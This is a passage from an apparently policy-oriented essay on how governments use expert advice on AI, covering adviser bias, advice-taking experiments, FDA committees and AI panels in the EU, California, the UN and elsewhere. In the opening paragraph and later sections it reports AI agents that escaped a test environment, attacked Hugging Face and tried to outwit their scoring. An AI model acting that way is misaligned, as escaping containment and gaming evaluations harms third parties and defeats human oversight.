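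Outsiders may also need a company's permission to study its failures. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it. The incident is closer to the real-world evidence that the sceptics of 2023 asked for, so some of them might give different forecasts today.

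Employees may know about such events earlier but have no right to discuss them. Before appointing a company researcher, an official should therefore ask what confidentiality terms the candidate has signed and whether the company would waive them for the panel. A member who cannot even hint at what they know brings the company's interests to the panel but adds little inside knowledge.

### Advisers whom the industry pays

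Company staff know the newest systems best, but their income depends on those systems. In interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her, SMARTmania reports. Her colleague Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. He may be right about his work, but anyone who wants to keep such a job has an incentive to believe the same.

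It is hard to know which way money would bias an adviser. A company might play down dangers to avoid regulation, or exaggerate its models' power to impress investors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as a researcher at Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, officials who rely on their public statements will underestimate how worried they are. But this is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check.

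The insiders' estimates are less unusual than the headlines suggest. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 10%, though for a wider range of outcomes and without a ten-year limit. Insiders may therefore differ from other researchers mainly in how soon they expect a disaster. Palisade's interviews cannot settle this, because it found interviewees through its own contacts, and a disproportionate number were from safety teams.

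Studies that compare people by employer give mixed results, but working in industry seems to make little difference by itself. In the 2018 conference survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that job role had no clear effect on forecasts after they allowed for the conference and other factors. In Field's survey, industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but the survey included so few industry staff that this could easily be chance. On the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, people in industry gave much the same forecasts as other experts.

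People at the frontier companies seem to hold different views from other experts. In interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics were more sceptical than frontier researchers about explosive growth. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Staff at frontier AI companies may expect faster progress because they have seen unpublished results, because people who expected it were keener to join, or because they gain from the belief. An official should give their opinions more weight if they have better information, and less if self-interest has shaped their beliefs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record the same people's forecasts before they joined a company, while they worked there and after they left. Until someone does this, an official can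 rely on company staff more for facts that others can verify, such as test results, than for their overall view of the risk.

### Whether governments defer too much to technologists

Even an adviser with no financial interest can stray outside their expertise. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, argues that American officials let computer scientists and technology executives answer questions that belong to other fields. He counted only four people with non-technical backgrounds among the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee. He also wrote that every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency.

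Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that studied whether the government should give researchers access to shared computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, but Mittelsteadt thought the main question was an economic one, whether the cost of computing kept newcomers out of AI. Only two paragraphs of the task force's 104-page report set out this problem, and most of the rest described how to run the service. He cites market research suggesting that computing costs are not a substantial barrier in most cases.

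That last point depends on what newcomers want to do, since renting enough computing power to run a small AI business costs far less than training a frontier model. But a panel led by an economist would have been more likely to ask about it. Technical experts can also set the political agenda. Mittelsteadt describes how Pennsylvania legislators proposed studying licences for powerful AI models soon after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested such licences to the US Senate.

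Mittelsteadt grants that governments know too little about technology. In one survey he cites, 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Defenders of technologists usually go further, arguing that people without technical knowledge will misjudge what AI can do, so their economic or legal analysis will start from false assumptions. Some evidence supports this. In 71% of the forecasts on the institute's monthly panel, according to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts. For example, the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. These figures do not show which group is right, but on AI benchmarks superforecasters have underestimated progress by more than experts have.

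The defence is weaker against specialists from other fields who follow AI closely. The economists on the monthly panel made forecasts similar to those of its computer scientists, so a government can probably find economists and lawyers whose understanding of the technology is no worse than a computer scientist's. But it should not assume that every economist or lawyer understands the technology that well.

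Many policy questions need both technical and economic knowledge. Suppose a ministry asks what share of customer calls AI will handle in five years. If models could handle 60% of calls but only a third of calls go to companies that adopt them, the answer is 20%. An engineer who assumed that every company would adopt them would say 60%. An economist who was right about adoption but thought models could handle only 15% of calls would say 5%. The ministry would get closer by asking the engineer what the models can do and the economist how widely companies will adopt them.

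## How officials respond to expert advice

Accurate advice improves a government's decisions only if officials change their minds in response to it. Psychologists have measured in laboratory experiments how far people move towards advice, and economists have run similar experiments with mayors and civil servants. Researchers have also compared the votes of advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's subsequent decisions.

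### How far people move towards advice

In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers calculate the weight of advice as

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an official expects 20 serious AI incidents next year, an adviser says 50, and the official changes the estimate to 32. The official moved 12 of the 30 incidents between the two estimates, so the weight given to the advice is 12/30, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the official ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the official adopted it completely.

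Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call people's tendency to favour their own opinion over an adviser's "egocentric discounting". Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the research and agreed that this generally makes people less accurate. Across 129 groups totalling 17,296 participants, the average weight given to advice was 0.39. The best weight is 0.5 if the participant and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

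The average weight rose to 0.48 when experimenters called the adviser an expert or gave other signs of quality. That is still too low if the adviser really is much better. If the adviser's errors are typically half as large as the official's, the best weight is 0.8. An official who gives 0.48 will then have an expected squared error 31% higher than one who adopts the adviser's number.

The best predictor of how much weight participants gave to advice was what experimenters had told them about the adviser. A minister may therefore respond to an adviser's title, even though credentials are a weak guide to accuracy. When participants knew little about the adviser, they gave more weight to advice on uncertain matters such as share prices (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). If ministers do the same, they will rely most on advisers for questions such as long-run AI risk, where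 advice is hard to check.

People also give several advisers little more weight than one. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) found that participants gave a set of opinions about the same total weight whether it contained two, four or eight. This is partly reasonable for a large panel, because its members' errors are correlated. But even if a 60-member panel is only as informative as about three independent experts, an official who is as accurate as one member should give the panel about three-quarters of the weight.

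Discounting advice may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants in advice experiments would do better if they took more advice, but that they live in a world where trusting people too much can be very harmful. Officials who often hear from companies with money at stake have good reason to be cautious, but if they discount everyone's advice, they will also learn less from advisers with nothing to gain.

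### Confident advisers

Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun published two experiments in 2013 on whether confidence makes advisers more persuasive. When participants could see how accurate the advisers had been, confidence helped the accurate ones, but confident advisers who had been wrong lost credibility. When this information was unavailable or cost money, participants followed confident advisers whether or not they were right. They were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record.

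A minister asking about the next decade of AI is in much the same position as the participants who had no information about accuracy. An overconfident adviser may keep the minister's trust for years, because nobody can yet show that the forecasts were wrong. This may help explain why Tetlock found that experts who often advised policymakers were more overconfident.

### Experiments with mayors and civil servants

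Laboratory participants mostly exchange numbers with strangers through a computer, so they may not behave like officials. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. They found that laboratory experiments and observations in organisations formed two separate bodies of research. Experiments with real officials help to connect the two.

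In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own area. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a real study in exchange for tickets to a lottery for a trip to the United States. Officials were willing to give up an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36.

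Officials who learned a result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, much as participants in laboratory experiments do. But 28% did not change their estimates, and 15% moved them away from the result. Some of this may be due to rounding, because officials could answer only in fairly large steps. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already believed.

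Officials gave more weight to large studies, but not as much more as the numbers would justify. They moved 33% of the way towards the results of two small studies, with about 130 children each, and 46% of the way towards those of two large ones, with 1,420 and 4,667. If a study of 130 children deserves a weight of 33%, the official's own opinion must be worth as much as a study of 260 children. The study of 1,420 should then get a weight of

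1,420 / (1,420 + 260) = 85%.

Part of the shortfall may be sensible, since even a very large study in Colombia or the United States leaves some doubt about what would happen in Brazil.

The second experiment measured what governments did. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes increase payment. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

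This is good evidence that information can change policy, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation alone raised the use of reminders by only about four points. Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a plain recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence did. Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and not politically sensitive, whereas a rule delaying the release of an AI model would be none of these.

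Tax officials whose mayors attended also ended up with more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread from mayors to their staff. The mayors had taken home a short written brief, which probably helped.

### Good news, uncertainty and local experts

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people respond to uncertainty in research results. They recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how likely a programme was to have various effects on school enrolment, saw invented results from two studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville randomly made the results better or worse than each person had expected, and varied the results' precision.

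Participants gave about 0.17 more weight to good news than to bad news, but the difference fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only people whose weights were between 0 and 1. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among Brazilian officials, so it is unclear how general this bias is.

Participants also paid too little attention to the precision of the results, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of three main comparisons. Vivalt and Coville estimate that participants' final 95% ranges were 31% narrower than they should have been. The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their predictions, despite knowing less about the studies. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to new results.

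People responded more to precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. A panel advising on AI could therefore tell a minister that a model solved 5 of 15 problems, instead of giving 33% with a range around it.

Officials may also respond more to the person who recommends a policy than to the evidence for it. In Vivalt, Coville and KC's *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (2024), 172 policymakers and aid staff chose between pairs of imaginary programmes, each with a study attached. The policymakers gave a local expert's recommendation as much weight as an extra 5.4 percentage points of school enrolment. The median effect in 36 studies of real cash transfer programmes was 5.1 points, so a recommendation could outweigh a typical programme's entire effect on enrolment. The 5.4-point estimate was significant only at the 10% level,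 and policymakers might choose differently if real children were affected.

A study from the policymakers' own country was worth even more, 6.4 points. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in the United States similarly favoured studies from places like their own. They also favoured larger studies, but did not prefer experiments to observational research, which is usually weaker evidence of cause and effect.

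These results suggest that a minister may give more weight to a national expert who vouches for an international AI report than to the evidence in it. The choice of expert would then be especially important, because ministers might never examine the evidence themselves.

### What American cities did with their own trials

Officials can believe a result and still not act on it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. City departments had good evidence from their own residents, on changes they had been willing to test, yet they adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials.

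The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes cities adopted. In the study, cities adopted 25% of the changes whose estimated effect was negative, nearly the same as the overall rate (quoted in Collins 2024, *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*).

Changes to messages that the city already sent were more likely to last than new messages, and this distinction was the best predictor of whether a change lasted. New letters cost money, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They concluded that organisational inertia was a more likely explanation than cost. When a department sends an existing letter again the next year, the change stays in place, but somebody has to decide to send a new letter again.

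DellaVigna and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners to predict what the cities would do. Both groups overestimated how much adoption depended on evidence. Members of an AI panel may make the same mistake and assume that a well-supported finding will lead to action without anyone arranging it.

With only 73 trials, the study could have missed a moderate effect of evidence. It also does not contradict the Brazilian experiment, in which mayors learned about a policy that most of them were not using. The two studies suggest that information can start a change, but that whether the change lasts depends heavily on routine. A recommendation to add a test to an existing safety evaluation may therefore have a better chance than one that requires a new office, even if the evidence for both is equally strong.

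### The FDA's advisory committees

The FDA sometimes asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether it should approve a product. The votes are not binding, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* explains. Because both the advice and the decision are clear, researchers can compare them, which is rarely possible in government.

The medical student Audrey Zhang and her colleagues examined 376 votes by FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency took the recommended action 78% of the time, according to the trade publication BioWorld. Joseph Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, covering only prescription drugs, and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the votes (*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, 2023). A study by the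 firm 3D Communications found that agreement had increased since 2015, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*.

The studies differ on whether the FDA was mostly stricter or more lenient than its committees when they disagreed. Zhang's figures imply that the FDA went against about 83 votes. It was stricter than the committee in 62 of these cases, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Of those 62 cases, 48 concerned new products. The FDA later approved 29 of these products, so it only delayed the approvals that the committee had recommended for them.

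Unlike Zhang's team, Daval and colleagues found that the FDA approved drugs after a negative vote more often than it refused them after a positive one, RAPS reports. Later approvals may explain part of the difference. If Zhang's team had counted the 29 delayed products as agreements, the FDA would still have been stricter in 33 cases and more lenient in about 21, so the rest of the difference probably comes from the different years and products the two studies covered.

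The FDA approves few drugs against an advisory committee's advice, and 3D Communications counted six such approvals from 2017 to 2022. The best known is the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, which the FDA approved in 2021 although 10 of the 11 committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, then studied the FDA's record with colleagues and found that it approved a new drug against a committee's vote about once a year.

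### Why agreement does not prove influence

A high rate of agreement may simply mean that the FDA and its committees read the same evidence in the same way. Suppose the agency's staff and a committee each reach the right answer 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases, even if neither ever hears the other's opinion. This is between the 78% and 88% that researchers found.

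The agency also helps decide which cases the committees see. Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* notes that the division reviewing a product usually decides whether to call a meeting. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, committees had considered 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. Agreement will be higher if reviewers call meetings mainly when they expect support than if they call them mainly for difficult cases. The rise in agreement since 2015 could therefore reflect a change in which cases reach the committees rather than greater respect for the committees.

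The wording of the question matters too. An agency that leans towards approval could ask whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for some patients, and one that leans against could ask whether they do for most. The same committee might truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Advice may influence an agency even when the agency disagrees with its advisers' conclusion. The FDA says it pays more attention to the thinking behind committee votes than to the totals, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree*. A committee that fails to change the agency's mind about approval might still persuade it to add a warning or require another trial.

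To measure the committee's influence, researchers would need to know what the FDA would have decided without it. That decision corresponds to the first estimate in the weight-of-advice formula. The voting record does not include it, but the agency could provide it by recording its staff's provisional decision before each meeting. In the Brazilian experiment, the mayors who received no invitation provided this comparison.

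### Decisions, justifications and changes of outlook

Advice can affect a government without changing a particular decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss, who wrote about research and government from the 1970s onward, distinguished several ways officials use research. Sometimes a finding changes a particular decision, as the research on reminder letters seems to have done in Brazil. Sometimes officials use research to support a position they already hold. More often, Weiss thought, ideas from many studies gradually change how officials see a problem, an effect she called "enlightenment".

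A committee is useful to an agency even when it merely confirms the agency's decision. The IBM Center for The Business of Government writes that independent recommendations, given in public, can increase trust in an agency and "lend credibility to its decisions". A committee can also restrain the agency, because it may publicly oppose a decision. After Aduhelm, FDA officials knew that overruling a nearly unanimous committee could lead to resignations and bad publicity. They may therefore avoid some decisions even if no committee has changed their minds about the evidence.

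Slow changes in outlook are harder to study, because no single decision reveals them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments miss this kind of influence. A minister might read several reports about people losing control of AI systems and act on none of them, but three years later ask about the danger when a company proposes to run a public service with AI agents. A study that measured influence by adopted recommendations would count those reports as failures.

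AI panels rarely vote on a single product. The closest equivalent to an FDA advisory committee's vote is the formal warning that the EU's scientific panel can send about a model. Otherwise, these panels mostly publish long reports on the whole field, so researchers cannot calculate how often government decisions match the advice. Governments can also use such a report more easily than a vote to justify opposing policies. The International AI Safety Report says that AI progress could accelerate or plateau, so a government can cite the first possibility to support regulation or the second to oppose it.

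If AI panels influence governments mainly by changing how officials think, the panels' mistakes may last a long time. Suppose a panel teaches officials to judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, and smaller models later become just as dangerous. Officials may keep using the old rule, without remembering where they learned it, even after the panel corrects it in its next report.

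## What happened to the advice of AI panels

AI panels have given advice in far fewer cases than the FDA's committees, so researchers have to trace each case from the advice to the decision. Dates help, since advice cannot have influenced a decision made before it was given. Official documents also help, although a government may credit its experts with a choice it made for other reasons.

### The EU expert group and the AI Act

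In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group to advise it on AI strategy, choosing the 52 members through an open call. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) counts 23 from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count lobbying associations as industry too, which brings industry to 26, or half the group. They note that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by the lobby group Digitaleurope, and by the expert group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

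The group spent nine months on a set of ethics guidelines, which came out in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, a member from the consumer organisation BEUC, said the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, had made sure it was removed. The final text mentions "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh up and document.

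Metzinger publicly criticised the guidelines before they appeared, calling them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for a panel that March (Metzinger, 2019). He later accused companies of "ethics washing", which Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) describes as funding research to create the illusion of action and so stall real regulation. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject.

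Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote, which said that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

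In June 2019 the group published a second document, on policy and investment, which contains 33 recommendations by the European Commission's count. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* reports that they included a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and called on governments and others to "define red lines". According to IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI*, the group also suggested sorting AI uses into "risk classes" and regulating each in proportion to its risk, but warned against excessive regulation. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the proposed ban but complained that the document's main aim was to spread AI as fast as possible.

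The Commission then published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. Two months later, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results. Members had to read about it in the press. The group had proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for each major European university, and the Commission ignored the proposal in the White Paper. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

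Their judgement came too early. The Commission proposed the AI Act a year later, and three of the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta list became part of the final law in some form.

| Red line that Metzinger and Bergmann drafted | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans it where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Automatic identification by face recognition | Bans police use in real time in public places, with exceptions |
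| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allows them, but users must usually be told they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Exempts military uses |

The guidelines, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, also influenced the Act. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposed Act, the rules for high-risk systems cover data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, most of which the guidelines had covered. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* found that the proposal had fully incorporated many of the group's requirements but not privacy, explainability, non-discrimination, or social and environmental well-being. ALLAI's founders include members of the expert group, so they know the guidelines well but also have an interest in seeing them adopted. Some of the gaps matter less than they seem to, since the EU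 already had a privacy law. *Recital 7* of the final Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

The group deserves less credit for the decision to legislate. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces the first public sign of such a law to a few cryptic sentences that the Commission wrote for a leaders' meeting in Sibiu, Romania, in May 2019. The meeting came after the group's guidelines but before its policy recommendations. Ursula von der Leyen then promised legislation before she became Commission president. In its memorandum, the Commission explained the proposal by citing her promise and requests from the European Parliament and national leaders. The guidelines had also dealt with "ethical" and "robust" AI but not "lawful" AI, as Smuha and colleagues (2021) note in *How the EU can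 achieve legally trustworthy AI*.

Even the idea of regulating by risk had more than one source. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a separate panel of 16 experts, proposed five levels of risk in October 2019. More than 1,250 people and organisations commented on the White Paper. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) places the expert group's input in the agenda-setting stage, before the European Commission began to draft a law. That seems about right, because the group supplied much of the vocabulary and several of the requirements for a law that politicians had decided to pass.

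### California's two groups of advisers

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, report incidents, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, what the state should do instead. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency about companies' safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks.

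Three months later, and exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law protects employees who raise concerns and makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits.

Several facts suggest that the report influenced the law. The governor who commissioned the report signed the law, and his office presented the law as a response to the report. Legislators added the main transparency rules after the report came out. However, the failed bill, SB 1047, had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the experts did not introduce these ideas. Their main contribution may have been helping the governor and legislators agree on which parts of SB 1047 to keep.

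Newsom appointed new advisers after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 23 September 2026 he named four experts to advise on recommendations required by an executive order, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who studies AI alignment
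- Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the US AI Safety Institute

The proposals they will consider include placing independent verifiers inside AI companies and requiring an emergency shut-off, or "kill switch", for frontier models. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included audit and shutdown requirements. The summer's incidents probably did more than any panel to bring these ideas back.

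It will be hard to tell how much difference the four advisers make. The order named the main proposals before they started, and all four welcomed the order when Newsom's office announced their appointment. If they recommend verifiers and a kill switch, that won't prove they influenced the governor. Their influence would be easier to see in details the order leaves open, such as who counts as an independent verifier.

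Another such detail is the definition of a critical safety incident. The order calls for one that covers loss of control, as in the Hugging Face attack. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury. So even if the advisers only settle the wording, they could greatly affect what companies must report.

### Two federal bodies in Washington

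President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out what AI developers, cloud companies and operators of services such as power grids should each do to use AI safely.

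The framework appeared nine days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees. The board had existed for less than a year. Some companies may have used the framework anyway, but the administration that had asked for it had left office and could no longer promote it or turn it into rules.

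The National AI Advisory Committee had a firmer legal basis, because Congress had provided for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Commerce Department named the first 27 members in 2022, after inviting nominations from the public. Nextgov's *27 Artificial Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* lists 12 members from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, and seven from universities. Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves predicted that their recommendations would be "building blocks for U.S. AI policy for decades to come".

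If an act of Congress requires a committee, a president cannot abolish it by executive order. But he can leave its seats empty or take advice from someone else, as Trump can from the technology executives on his own council.

The committee's influence is also hard to trace because it advised on AI policy as a whole. The committee made many recommendations while the Biden administration was producing many AI policies, so some would have matched by chance.

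### From a UN advisory body to the UN panel

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Three days later, world leaders committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025.

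The dates make it less clear that this was a complete success. Diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months, so the final report came too late to have much effect on it. The advisory body could have influenced the negotiators earlier, through its interim report of December 2023 and its contacts with governments. However, Canada and France had already announced plans for an international panel in 2018. The United Nations' own short history of the panel starts with the compact and does not mention the advisory body.

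Governments also settled the details themselves. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that these countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments did agree to limit the UN's own role. They refused to let its digital technologies office provide the panel's secretariat alone and gave the job to a group of UN agencies.

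The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. Oweke notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each round of reports. It takes this long partly because governments review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, but a government that later rejects a finding then has to contradict text it accepted. No government approved the AI panel's text, and the United States had voted against appointing its members.

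Newspapers highlighted the preliminary report's warnings about catastrophic risks and the speed of AI progress. This shows that the report got attention, but not that any government changed a policy because of it. A few months would be very little time for a government to do so. The panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports. These could reach ministers before they make a decision, but Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

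### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government. Ministers therefore had a new text before each of the next two AI summits, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025.

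Thirty governments have supported the report by nominating advisers, but this does not commit them to its findings or to any policy. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit, even though the United Kingdom had commissioned the report. The British government wanted clearer commitments on global governance and more attention to national security; it was not rejecting the science. Its refusal shows that a government can commission a report on risk without being obliged to join an international agreement that follows it.

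The report's rules let its writers record dissenting views where experts cannot agree. This makes it easier for governments with different policies to support the same document. It also makes the report's influence harder to detect, since governments can cite it in support of opposing policies.

The report's ideas may also spread through the people who write it. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts prepared after wide consultation. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they are obeying the AI Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. But if the code and the report recommend the same safety test, it is hard to tell whether the drafters took it from the report or both reflect what Bengio and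 other specialists already thought.

### The EU scientific panel's first months

The EU's 60-member panel started work just as the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules it advises on.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the panel |
| 31 July | Officials confirm that OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Commission about their agents' attacks |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
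| Late August | The Commission asks AI companies for information about safety and security |
| 9 October | The panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting, its first in person |

The panel did not discover the summer's incidents. An official said both companies had told the Commission about them before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The first requests for information also went out before the special meeting. Arab48 reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

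The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that after 9 October, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies about every time a model had escaped containment, whether these escapes had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security as a result.

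This is a small contribution, but the link between the advice and an official action is unusually direct. The Commission says that members supplied questions, and companies received requests that included them. But the Commission does not say which questions came from the panel, and it has an interest in showing that its new panel is useful. AI Office staff might have asked much the same questions without help. Publishing the staff's draft beside the final request, once the investigation allowed it, would show what the panel added.

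The requests may also run into a legal problem. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, and the incidents happened during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, the Commission would be unable to enforce even excellent advice from the panel about these incidents.

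The panel's strongest formal power is the qualified alert. Members can send one to the Commission if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). It can also lead the Commission to place the model under stricter rules.

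The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no alert. The AI Office already knew about the incidents and was using its power to demand information, so an alert would have added mainly publicity. Its absence need not mean that the panel was timid or that members saw no danger. Alerts should matter more when the office has missed a danger, or knows about it and is reluctant to act. Counting alerts would therefore be a poor way to measure the panel's influence.

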